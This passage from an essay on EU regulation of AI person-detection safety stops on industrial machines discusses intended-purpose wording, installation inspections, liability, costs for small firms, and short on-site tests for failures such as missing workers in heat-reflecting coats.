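Some checks recur over time. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a certificate for a machine type lasts at most five years. The notified body would then re-examine the type, but not each factory that uses it.

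### When only the surroundings differ

Suppose the firm tests its packaging machine in warehouses and describes the purpose of the stop as "detecting people in industrial workplaces". A foundry then buys one. The model and the stated purpose are the same, but the foundry's workers wear heat-reflecting coats, which don't appear in the firm's data. This could be the most dangerous change that occurs while the machine is in use, but it triggers nothing in the table.

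Whether the foundry falls within the intended purpose depends on how the firm words that purpose. If the firm had written "detecting people in ordinary clothing in dry indoor warehouses", the foundry would be outside it and the buyer would have been warned. The firm has a commercial reason to prefer the broad wording, since it can then sell to foundries. But where the AI Act's data rule applies, a broader purpose requires data from more kinds of workplace. That should discourage vague claims, provided that whoever assesses the product asks which workplaces the data came from.

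Other laws partly fill the gap. Under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment, if safety depends on how equipment is installed, the employer must have it inspected after installation and again after assembly at a new site. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a new check because equipment has moved. But the inspection is meant to confirm that the equipment is correctly installed and works properly, so an inspector might approve a machine after walking up to it once in ordinary clothes and seeing it stop.

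Data protection law may also matter, because a camera that films workers can process personal data. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the textbook *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, explains that an organisation using someone else's AI system will be responsible for harm if the system fails. The organisation therefore needs to understand clearly what the system can and can't do. This liability gives the foundry a reason to test the system but no method for doing so, and it applies only after someone has been harmed.

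### Local tests and small adopters

The argument for requiring a test at each new kind of site is that the maker can't foresee every site and, unlike the customer, usually doesn't know what the workers there wear.

The main objection to the rules is their cost. A foundry with 12 workers needs as many trials to show a given recall as a carmaker with 12,000, but the carmaker can spread the expense over hundreds of machines. Outside assessors may also be scarce, since the Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine learned safety functions. If complying costs too much, a small firm may keep an old machine with no person detection, which could be worse than a new one with an imperfect detector.

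Existing relief for small firms reduces fees and paperwork, but the firm still needs just as many images of people in foundry coats. Notified bodies must take small firms' interests into account when setting fees, and the 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized providers under the AI Act use simpler documentation and quality management.

Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, suggests using AI for now only in assistance functions that make no formal contribution to reducing risk, because a rigorous safety proof is so difficult. A light curtain could protect the workers while the camera helps avoid unnecessary stops. This would save a small firm much of the cost of proving safety. But under the amended AI Act, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker calls it an assistance function. If the camera can override the light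 curtain, it is probably a safety component.

A short local test seems a reasonable compromise. The maker would remain responsible for the large trials, and each customer would check only for gross failures. If the detector misses one in ten workers in foundry coats, 30 independent approaches have a 96% chance of producing at least one miss. If it misses one in 100, the chance is only 26%, so the short test can't replace the maker's trials. But several of the failure rates measured in practice were far higher than one in ten, and an afternoon of walking up to the machine would probably have exposed those failures.

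The Machinery Regulation already requires makers, where applicable, to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and to supply any special equipment needed. Where appropriate, makers must also describe the test procedures. A regulator or a standard could build on this by requiring that the procedure for a camera that detects people include the clothing, lighting and postures found at the customer's site. A foundry that finds a failure probably can't retrain the software itself, but it can install a light curtain or keep people away from the machine until the maker has fixed the problem.
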